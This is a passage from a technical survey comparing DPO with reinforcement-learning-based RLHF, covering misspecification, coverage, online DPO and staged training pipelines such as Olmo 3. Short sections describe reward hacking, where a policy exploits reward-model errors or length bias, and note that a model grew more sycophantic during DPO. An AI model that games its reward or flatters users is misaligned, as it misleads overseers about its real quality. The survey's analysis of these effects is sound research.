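Splitting preference pairs into single labels discards the record of which responses people compared, and it labels a response good when people only judged it better than another. Developers who already have reliable pairs therefore have less reason to switch to training on single labels than developers with many thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. If the second group had to train on pairs, they could use only the few prompts that have both a good and a bad response.

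## The case for a separate reward model

DPO, KTO and BCO all use the policy as its own reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that this has no drawback if the policy can represent any distribution over responses. Real networks can't, and real datasets contain only a tiny share of the possible responses. Several theoretical studies conclude that, under these conditions, two-stage RLHF can reach a better policy than DPO from the same comparisons, although some of them also find conditions that favour DPO.

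### When the policy cannot represent the true reward

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the truth. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) works out which policy DPO chooses in that case, assuming that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that the dataset is large enough to reveal the true choice probabilities.

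Minimising the DPO loss is then the same as minimising

$$\sum_{x,\,y,\,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*_{x,y,y'} \,\|\, p^{\theta}_{x,y,y'}\big).$$

Here n is the number of times people compared the two responses, p* is the true probability that they choose y over y′, and p^θ is the same probability as predicted by the policy's implicit rewards. If the policy can represent the true rewards, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise DPO trades errors on some pairs against errors on others, giving the most weight to the pairs that people compared most often. Geometrically, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that the policy can express.

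The paper gives an example with one prompt and three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ, and the probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so each response has a probability of one third. Raising θ makes A more likely relative to C, but makes B less likely by the same factor. The policy therefore can't favour both A and B over C, although both have higher rewards.

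Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, and people choose A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. The policy's implicit gap between A and C is βθ, so DPO sets θ close to 1/β. With β = 10, the results are as follows.

| Policy | θ | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
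| DPO | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 1.97 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | −0.05 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 2.02 |

DPO makes the second-best response the most likely one and lowers the average reward below the reference model's. RLHF moves θ the other way, because its objective averages the reward over everything the policy generates, including B. More data in the same proportions would not help DPO, but changing the proportions would. If the two pairs that include B are equally common, DPO moves θ in the wrong direction only when more than about 65% of the comparisons are between A and C.

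The general analysis assumes a large beta, which keeps the policy close to the reference model. This lets Gopalan and colleagues replace the curved set of rewards the policy can express with a flat approximation. The example doesn't depend on this approximation, because the gaps between its implicit rewards are exactly proportional to θ. With a beta of 1, DPO's average reward falls further, to 1.85.

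RLHF's success in the example depends on learning B's reward. With unlimited data, even a small share of comparisons involving B is enough for this. In a real dataset dominated by A and C, a reward model might estimate B's reward poorly. A policy with one parameter is also an extreme case, so the example proves that DPO can fail in this way but doesn't show how often this happens with language models.

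### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives every response in the dataset an extra adjustable number δ during training. The margin becomes

$$\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) + \delta(x,y_w) - \delta(x,y_l).$$

Without a restriction, the extra numbers could account for all the choices and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only adjustments that would leave RLHF's best policy unchanged if someone added them to the true rewards. Close to the reference model, this condition is

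$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] = 0.$$

In the example, the condition requires A and B to have the same adjustment, δ. The rewards of 2, 3 and 1 then split into the policy's part (−0.5, 0.5 and 0) and the adjustments (2.5, 2.5 and 1). When beta is 10, the policy's part corresponds to a θ of −0.05, which matches RLHF to two decimal places. The proportions of the comparisons no longer matter, because the policy and the adjustments together can fit every pair exactly.

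For large networks, AuxDPO enforces the condition only approximately, through a penalty on each batch. Gopalan and colleagues tested it with Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. The model scored 25.4% before training. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, with right answers chosen and wrong ones rejected, it scored 46.6% with DPO, 47.2% with IPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. In tests on smaller models, AuxDPO also did better than DPO when only the last block or a small adapter was trainable, the settings where misspecification should be worst.

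These are large gains over DPO, but the experiments didn't include two-stage RLHF, so they don't show that AuxDPO matches the method it is meant to imitate. The extra numbers may also help by absorbing mistaken labels.

### Responses missing from the data

A policy that can represent the true rewards can still go wrong, because DPO's loss depends only on responses in the dataset. RLHF computes its KL penalty on responses sampled from the current policy, but DPO training never samples any.

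Suppose the dataset contains two equally good responses, each with a reference probability of 0.5, and the reference model never produces a third. With a beta of 0.1, a policy could lower both probabilities to 0.3. Both implicit rewards would fall to about −0.05, but the margin between them would still be zero, so the loss wouldn't change. The remaining 0.4 would go to the third response, which the data contain no information about.

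*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar construction to prove that a policy's implicit rewards can be almost perfectly accurate on the reference model's responses while the policy's KL divergence from that model is infinite. RLHF would penalise the third response as soon as the policy began to produce it. If the reward model's scores all lie between −R and R, the final KL divergence cannot exceed 2R/β. It is reasonable to assume bounded scores because developers commonly clip or normalise them.

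The general results use a coverage constant C, the largest factor by which a policy can raise any response's probability over the reference model's. If the learned reward has a mean squared error of ε on the reference model's responses, the trained policy's shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to C√ε. C has to cover every policy that training might produce for DPO, but only those within the KL limit for RLHF.

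Llama 3 has about 10^51 possible ten-token responses, so at least one must have a reference probability of 10^−51 or less. If the policy could be any distribution, DPO's constant would be at least 10^51 and the guarantee would be useless. RLHF's constant is never larger than DPO's, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that it can also be exponentially large.

DPO may still work when its guarantee is useless. Gopalan and colleagues doubt that DPO would return the policy in Song and colleagues' construction. Networks also generalise to responses they haven't seen. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses described by the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Suppose that the data contain only the first two, and that people prefer the second. If a policy's scores are linear in these features, raising the second response relative to the first raises the third even more. Starting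 from equal probabilities, an update that changes the scores to −1, 0 and 1 gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The chosen response has become less likely, but if the true reward is linear in the same features, the third response is the best. Likelihood displacement can therefore help when the best response isn't in the data.

Good coverage isn't enough either. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, the reference model gives every response a probability of one third, so C is at most 3, and DPO still fails. Song and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply there because it assumes accurate implicit rewards, which a misspecified policy can't provide.

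Song and colleagues also propose a partial remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). It keeps DPO's loss and adds a penalty on the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, measured on new, unlabelled samples from the policy. On the Reddit summaries, the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model rose from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5% with HyPO, and its KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. The result was still below PPO's. Keeping the policy close to the reference model seems to recover only some of RLHF's advantage.

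### Whether judging is easier to learn than generating

It is not obvious why a separate reward model should help. It learns from the same comparisons as DPO, and its scores for new responses can't add any information about people's preferences beyond what those comparisons contain. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, the policy can represent the optimum, and training finds the exact optimum.

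Their experiments on Reddit summaries gave a different result. Pythia policies trained on new samples ranked by a reward model had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher than those trained with ordinary DPO, with GPT-4o as the judge. Both methods used the same supervised model, human comparisons and loss function.

Swamy and colleagues argue that a separate reward model helps because recognising a good response is often simpler than producing one. In a maze, for example, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to know which way to turn at every junction. If training can find a simple reward model from limited data, reinforcement learning only has to search the policies that are optimal for simple reward models, whereas DPO has to search all policies.

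Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, give the mathematical reason why the policy has more to learn. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each next token by e^(q/β), where

$$q(y_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \,\big|\, x, y_1, \dots, y_t\big]$$

is an average over the ways in which the reference model might finish the response. Suppose that an answer has a reward of 2 if it ends correctly and 0 otherwise, and that beta is 1. If the reference model reaches a correct ending 10% of the time after one opening word and 50% of the time after another, the values of q for the two words are 0.49 and 1.43. A reward model only has to recognise correct endings. The policy also has to learn how likely the reference model is to reach one from every possible beginning.

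In tests of their explanation, Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, so judging summaries apparently doesn't need a large network. Nearly tripling the training data with extra prompts barely raised the win rate, which suggests that the advantage did not come simply from having more samples.

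They also tried two tasks in which judging should be no easier than generating. In one, the model wrote two-word summaries, and the reward model's advantage shrank to about one percentage point. In the other, the reward was word overlap with a human-written summary. A judge would need to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. The reward model gave no advantage on this task. Both results fit the explanation, although two-word summaries may also leave less room for any method to improve.

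Implicit and explicit reward models can share the same data, loss and underlying network, and differ only in how they compute the score. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) agree that implicit models tend to generalise worse, especially on unfamiliar data. But they present evidence against the explanation that generating is harder than judging, so the gap is better established than its cause.

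### How much data each method needs

Shi and colleagues also prove that a separate reward model can learn from fewer comparisons, even when neither model is misspecified. In their example, a response has two tokens and d features, but only k of the features affect the part of the reward that comes from the first token. With n comparisons, a reward model fitted to use only a few features can reach a squared error of about k log(d)/n, while DPO's error is about d/n. DPO's policy has to fit the values q, which combine the reward with the reference model's output probabilities, so many features become relevant.

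The practical advantage may be modest. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that 4.2% to 7.5% of a reward model's features matter. With 4,096 features, k log(d) is then between about a third and two thirds of d, ignoring constants. Achieving the smaller error also requires searching over sets of features, which is impractical at this scale. The efficient version has an error bound proportional to √(k log(d)/n), which for large datasets is weaker than DPO's d/n. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither procedure. Still, when Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, the separate reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

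*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) is more favourable to DPO. It assumes that rewards are linear in d_R features and that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, apart from the normalising constant. With n comparisons, the error from limited data is then about √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO. DPO's error shrinks faster as the dataset grows, so if both have d features, DPO has the smaller error once n exceeds d/β². For 1,000 features, that is 1,000 comparisons at β = 1 and 100,000 at β = 0.1.

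However, Nika and colleagues measure performance by reward alone, so the KL penalty adds an error to both methods that grows with beta. RLHF can avoid this error by setting beta to zero, but DPO can't, because its other error would become infinite. If DPO uses the beta that balances its two errors, its overall error is about √(d_P/n), and which method does better depends on which model has fewer features. Nika and colleagues also conclude that RLHF does better when there are fewer comparisons than features. But in that range, ignoring constants, both bounds exceed 1, the largest possible error when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bounds give little evidence about which method is better.

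### When the reward model is the weaker part

A reward model can be misspecified too. Shi and colleagues compared the two methods with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, measuring performance by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
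| Policy cannot | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better | Either can win; they tie if both models can express the same rewards |

Gopalan and colleagues' example belongs in the lower left cell. The upper right cell is the best case for DPO, because a faulty reward model loses information that a sufficiently flexible policy could have used. Nika and colleagues find the same in their setting. If the best linear reward is wrong by up to ε, RLHF's guarantee includes an error of 2ε that more data cannot remove, whereas reducing beta as the dataset grows can shrink DPO's extra error.

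Shi and colleagues checked these predictions with GPT-2 Large, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output. RLHF did better with a weak policy, and a version of DPO that trains on new samples did better with a weak reward model. When both were weak, RLHF did worse, but in that test the reward model was less expressive than the policy.

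It is harder to say which cell describes a large language model. InstructGPT's developers trained a policy with 175 billion parameters against a reward model with 6 billion. InstructGPT's success suggests that judging responses doesn't require as large a network as writing them, but a reward model that small could also miss qualities that the policy can learn. Shi and colleagues cite the film-review experiment, where DPO beat PPO, as a case of a weak reward model, but PPO lost there even with the true rewards.

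### How a policy exploits reward-model errors

Even small errors in a reward model can matter, because training the policy selects for outputs that benefit from them. If the reward model is misspecified, the policy may learn to exploit its weaknesses instead of improving. Liu, Shi and Sun list this problem, known as reward hacking, first among the limitations of PPO-based RLHF.

TheSIZE of the effect depends on beta. Suppose that the reward model's errors on the reference model's responses are independent of true quality and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. RLHF's optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by e^(score/β), so its responses are overrated by s²/β on average. With a standard deviation of 0.5, that is 0.5 points at a beta of 0.5, and 2.5 points at a beta of 0.1. A real advantage of 2.5 points would win 92% of comparisons, but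 this advantage comes only from scoring errors, which move the policy away from the reference model for no benefit. If the overrated responses are also worse than average, true quality can fall, as it did when OpenAI optimised its summariser too hard.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't remove errors in the reward. Shi and colleagues point out that DPO's policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so the policy already includes any errors in that reward. RLHF carries an additional risk because its reward model must score unfamiliar responses. DPO never scores such responses during training, but the finished policy can still produce them.

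## Tests of DPO against reinforcement learning, and its use in current models

In theory, either method can perform better, depending on the policy, the reward model and the data, so developers have to rely on experiments. Many of these experiments change both the loss and the training data. PPO and GRPO use a different loss from DPO and train on responses that the policy has just generated, whereas ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set. If reinforcement learning does better, the reason may be the algorithm or the fresher data. Researchers can separate the two explanations by running DPO on fresh responses as well.

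### PPO's lead in 2024

PPO had produced ChatGPT and Claude, but by early 2024 the best results on academic benchmarks often came from DPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues asked whether PPO could do much better on those benchmarks if applied more carefully. In their first attempt, PPO made Code Llama 34B worse at APPS, a set of programming problems. The model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five tries after supervised fine-tuning, but only 18.0% after PPO. Putting the advantages in each batch on a common scale brought the figure back to 38.1%. A larger batch raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model towards the policy raised it to 44.4%.

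The tuned version of PPO beat DPO on dialogue. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B with each method on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO won 42% of the comparisons, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties. The researchers also tried iterative DPO, in which the model writes new responses before each round of training and a reward model labels them. PPO won 36% of the comparisons against this version and lost 28%, so fresh data may explain about a third of the original gap.

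Fresh data made a larger difference in safety training. The next table shows results for Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with a safety label for each response and a helpfulness label for each pair. The researchers preferred the more helpful response when both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. Separate evaluation models measured safety and helpfulness, with the helpfulness of a publicly released model set to zero.

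| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

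With fresh responses, DPO became as safe as PPO, but it remained much less helpful. Filtering the old data also made DPO safer, which fits Razin and colleagues' finding that pairs of refusals can make a model refuse less. However, helpfulness decided the label only in pairs where both responses were safe, and removing those pairs lowered DPO's helpfulness by more than five points.

The largest gap was in code. On CodeContests, a model writes 1,000 programs for each competition problem and submits ten. Code Llama 34B solved 15.2% of the problems after supervised fine-tuning, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after ordinary DPO, which left it writing meaningless fragments. On APPS, iterative DPO did not improve on supervised fine-tuning at any of three model sizes, but PPO did not improve the smallest model either. The labels came from test suites, so a faulty reward model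 cannot explain these results. Stale data alone cannot explain them either.

These results are still weak evidence that DPO cannot learn to program. A score of zero looks more like a failed training run than a limit of DPO, and the 18.0% from the first PPO run shows how misleading one bad configuration can be. Xu and colleagues improved PPO's training procedure step by step, while most of their DPO experiments varied the data and starting model.

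### How much the algorithm matters

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied one component of training at a time. They began with Tulu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 that averaged 56.8 on a suite of 11 benchmarks, and trained it with DPO on 14 different preference datasets. The resulting averages ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. They then trained the model on each of five datasets with DPO and, separately, with PPO, using the same labelled pairs. PPO did better on all five, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The mean difference of 0.7 points was statistically significant, but it was less than a tenth of the 9.5-point range across the 14 datasets.

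The overall difference was small, but the differences in individual areas were larger. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. Models trained with PPO were much more likely to work through a mathematics problem step by step without an example to copy, which may explain the gain in reasoning.

The best dataset was UltraFeedback. The two worst contained votes by volunteers on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. Training on these votes reduced the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with one dataset and to 58.1 with the other, apparently because the volunteers often preferred the more toxic answer. Averaging separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty worked better than using a single overall rating. On UltraFeedback, averaging raised DPO's average score from 60.3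 to 61.0, about as much as switching to PPO did on a typical dataset.

A better reward model helped PPO less than expected. When Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, the gain over the supervised model from picking the best of 16 responses rose from 5.8 points to 10.3. After PPO training, the larger reward model raised the average only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics test rose from 53% to 58%. PPO can also train on prompts that have no labelled responses, which helped more when the goal was narrow. With the larger reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set, accuracy on the test rose from 46% before PPO to 62% after it. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to a general mixture did not improve overall performance.

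The researchers repeated part of the comparison with Llama 3 8B. DPO averaged 64.1 and PPO 64.9, or 65.8 with the large reward model. One sentence in the paper says that DPO did better in this test, but PPO's scores are higher.

Both methods used the same labels in these experiments, but only PPO generated new responses during training. The 0.7-point difference is therefore the combined effect of PPO's loss, its reward model and these new responses.

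### DPO with fresh responses

Nothing in DPO's loss requires an old dataset. Online DPO repeats the following steps throughout training:

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. A judge scores them. The judge can be a reward model, another language model or a program that checks answers.
3. The training program makes a preference pair from one high-scoring and one low-scoring response.
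4. It updates the policy on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.
5. The updated policy writes the next set of responses.

Semi-online DPO updates the policy several times before copying its new parameters into the model that generates the responses. Iterative DPO does the same, but usually goes through a whole dataset between copies.

The procedure loses two of DPO's original advantages. It has to sample responses during training, and it needs a judge to label them because people cannot do so at every step. A reward model's errors can therefore affect the policy again. The update is still simpler than PPO's, with no critic and only two responses per prompt.

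Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used this procedure to separate the effect of fresh responses from the effect of the algorithm. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, using a program to check the answers, and in separate runs on 1,000 requests people had made to ChatGPT, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model to score the responses. For mathematics, they paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one and skipped problems where the responses were all right or all wrong. For chat, they paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest.

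In the offline runs, the model's starting version generated the responses, and the judge used in the online runs labelled them. The offline runs differed from the online ones only in how out of date the responses became. GPT-4o judged the two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
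| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Training on recently generated responses mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Moving from offline to online DPO added 5 points on Math500 and 23 on AlpacaEval 2. Online DPO scored higher than GRPO by less than 1 point on Math500 and about 4 points on AlpacaEval 2, while GRPO scored about 4 points higher on Arena-Hard. The AMC23 results have standard errors of about 4 to 7 points, which are too large to distinguish the methods.

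For mathematics, refreshing the responses only once every 100 updates gave 58.9 on Math500, as good as any other method. For chat, which had far fewer prompts, the same interval made training unstable. Longer intervals let the computers that generate responses work in parallel with those that train the policy, without waiting for each update.

The success in mathematics also weakens the apparent evidence against DPO in Xu and colleagues' coding results. Both studies trained the model on its own answers with nearly perfect labels, yet online DPO matched GRPO in mathematics, while iterative DPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning in coding. Programming may be harder for DPO than mathematics, but differences in settings and in how often the data was refreshed are at least as likely to explain the results.

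Fresh responses may also reduce likelihood displacement. Lanchantin and colleagues added a supervised term for the chosen responses, a common remedy, and found no benefit, because the chosen responses had not lost much probability without it. They also paired every correct response with every incorrect one instead of choosing a single pair, which made no substantial difference.

During online training, DPO sometimes diverged suddenly, and in mathematics, responses could collapse to very short ones if the reference model stayed fixed. The policy's word choice became much less varied in all the mathematics runs with fresh data, including GRPO's. In the chat runs, responses grew longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores.

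Another reason for some caution about the chat scores is that the 8-billion-parameter model had probably learned to write answers that automated judges rate highly, without becoming more capable than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. After online DPO on chat prompts, it scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 43.5 for the larger model, but its own Math500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on both kinds of prompt together avoided this loss, with scores of 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2. All these results come from one starting model.

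### DPO as a stage before reinforcement learning

Developers can use both methods on the same model. Tulu 3 went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) kept this order for a newer family of 7- and 32-billion-parameter models from the Allen Institute for AI. The family includes Think models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models, which answer directly.

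DPO was used to improve the Think models after supervised fine-tuning on a large collection of reasoning examples, when more imitation no longer helped. Further fine-tuning on responses from Qwen3-32B, a strong reasoning model, lowered a 7-billion-parameter development model's average on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, even though Qwen3-32B averaged 83.2. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that the development model had already learned from better examples.

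The same responses became useful when the researchers paired them with worse ones. For each prompt, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B, which averaged 35.1 on the benchmarks, wrote the rejected one. DPO on these pairs raised the development model's average to 72.9. The researchers took the method from earlier work on "delta learning", which is based on the idea that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than the quality of either response. If a larger model reasons more carefully than a smaller one, the policy can learn from the contrast between their answers, even when the larger model's answers are not good enough to copy.

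The final Think dataset had 200,000 prompts. According to Blank and colleagues, the Instruct dataset combined 125,000 delta-learning pairs with 125,000 pairs that a GPT model had judged and 10,000 from longer conversations. For the judged pairs, Ettinger and colleagues at first just switched to a newer, stronger judge and newer, stronger models to write the responses, but the resulting data was worse than the set they had used for the previous Olmo. They suspected that nearly all the responses were now good, which left too little contrast. They therefore made sure that weak models contributed to every set of responses, and always used the worst response as the rejected one.

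The next table shows scores after each stage for the 32-billion-parameter models. AIME is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFEval and IFBench test whether answers follow precise instructions.

| Benchmark | Think: supervised | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: supervised | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
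| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.3 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 93.8 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 68.1 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 83.6 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO produced most of the improvement in programming and all of the improvement in chat. Reinforcement learning did more than DPO for competition mathematics and, in the Think model, for following instructions, which DPO had made slightly worse. It also undid much of DPO's improvement in chat. The Think model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 9.5 points during DPO and fell by the same amount afterwards. That model had an extended period of reinforcement learning, whereas an earlier version with about a third as many training steps had kept a score of 74.2.

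To find out whether DPO was worth including, the researchers also applied reinforcement learning directly to the supervised 7-billion-parameter Think model. The model averaged 70.1 after supervised training, 71.9 with reinforcement learning alone, 72.7 with DPO alone and 74.1 with both. These are single runs, and the two methods used different data, so DPO's small lead over reinforcement learning does not show that it is the better algorithm. The more useful result is that combining them scored higher than either alone. With reinforcement learning, the model without DPO caught up or came close on the tasks being trained directly, but the DPO model kept its lead on others, such as open-ended chat.

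DPO may also have given reinforcement learning more correct solutions to strengthen. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a correct solution only if the policy sometimes produces it. When the researchers allowed up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem, the DPO model solved more than the supervised one, so it had apparently gained new solutions and not just become more consistent.

Running DPO first also makes sense because sampling responses during reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, 20 groups of eight GPUs generated responses while eight groups trained the policy, and the training GPUs still spent 75% of their time waiting. For the 7-billion-parameter model, generation took about 14 times as much computation as training. Offline DPO needs each response to be generated only once, and later projects can reuse the data.

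*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes one such project. Its model is a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the many small networks, or experts, in a layer. The developers ran DPO on 150,000 of Olmo 3's pairs, between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and at first it made the model less accurate. The same recipe had not harmed a model without experts. The cause appeared to be a mechanism that spreads tokens evenly among the experts. Its settings were meant for the much higher learning rates of earlier stages. With the mechanism on, 54% of tokens had a different main expert after DPO than before. Switching it off reduced this to 5%, and DPO then improved the quality of responses without harming reasoning.

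Training pipelines with many stages can improve a model's average score while making it worse at particular tasks. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe how Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen3.5-397B, an open model, for legal, tax and journalistic work. The final training run cost less than $450,000. The average across all benchmarks rose from 73.0 to 78.5, with large gains in handling long documents (53.0 to 75.3) and political neutrality (51.5 to 97.3). But scores fell for coding (43.9 to 39.9), factuality (76.2 to 73.7), mathematics (94.9 to 94.0), robustness (66.7 to 60.3) and resistance to adversarial prompts (95.9 to 93.4).

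Chen and colleagues describe forgetting as almost completely eliminated, which seems too strong for a model that lost six points in robustness. The comparison covers the whole pipeline, from further training on selected text to reinforcement learning, so it cannot show which stage caused the losses. The researchers also made a related model, Snowdon, by giving the same Qwen model a different set of values. Snowdon scored only 42.2 for robustness and 78.8 for resisting adversarial prompts, so changing a model's values may account for part of the losses.

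### The limits of delta learning

In delta learning, a response's label depends only on which model wrote it. The policy can therefore learn to recognise the writer instead of the better answer. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how much a single irrelevant habit, such as the use of bold text, can give away. Suppose that the habit appears in a proportion p of the larger model's responses and a proportion q of the smaller one's. A classifier that looks at nothing else can then identify the chosen response with accuracy

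$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p - q|.$$

If the larger model uses bold text in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, the classifier is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not help, because the difference between their habits stays the same. When the pairs come from many models, the same habit may appear in the chosen response in one pair and the rejected response in another, so it predicts the choice less reliably.

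To test this, the researchers took the prompts from a dataset made for OLMo 2, in which many models had written the responses and a language model had labelled them. They had pairs of models from the same family write new responses, and always labelled the larger model's response as the preferred one. They then trained several small models with DPO on each version of the data, trying a range of learning rates and betas. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 gained an average of 4.8 points across four benchmarks with the original data, but lost 0.1 points with data from single pairs of models.

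During training, models given single-pair data ranked the chosen response above the rejected one about 27% more accurately than models given the original data, yet they improved less on the benchmarks. They had apparently learned the habits of the models that wrote the responses. In the Qwen and Gemma pairs, the larger model's response was longer more than 80% of the time. A simple classifier given only formatting, not length, could also tell chosen responses from rejected ones on mathematics problems, and for one pair of models it did so perfectly.

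Using nine models instead of two, still without a judge, improved the average result for three of the four models tested. For Gemma 2 2B, the gain from DPO rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. This was still well below the gain from the original data, so more variety solves only part of the problem. Curci and colleagues did not remove the stylistic differences directly, so there is some doubt about how much of the damage those differences cause.

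These results are hard to reconcile with the large gains in Olmo 3, but the experiments differ in several ways. Curci and colleagues trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, using short answers without long chains of reasoning. Reasoning may provide a stronger signal of quality, since a 0.6-billion-parameter model makes many more mistakes over a long solution. The Instruct version of Olmo 3 was also trained on judged pairs to balance the others, and its developers found that the two kinds worked better together. Olmo 3 still became more sycophantic during DPO, which Blank and colleagues traced to the tendencies of the two Qwen models.

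For delta-learning pairs, people chose the prompts and the two models and assumed that the larger model's answer was better, without comparing the responses. A GPT model made the comparison in the judged pairs for Olmo 3 and in UltraFeedback, and a reward model or an answer checker did so in the online experiments. DPO's success in these pipelines is therefore evidence that models can learn from contrasts using its loss, but it is little evidence of how well they learn what people want. Ettinger and colleagues write that earlier projects used preference training mainly to align models with human values, whereas they use it to make a model more capable.

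## The case for ranking several responses at once

DPO trains on two responses at a time, but developers often have more for each prompt. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and UltraFeedback has four rated responses per prompt. Supporters of listwise methods, which compute their loss on the whole ranking, argue that a ranking contains much more information than a single pair and that DPO wastes the extra information.

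### The Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. A person picks the best of all K responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left. At each step, the probability of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its score. If y₁ came first, y₂ second and so on, the probability of the whole ranking is

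$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \cdots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

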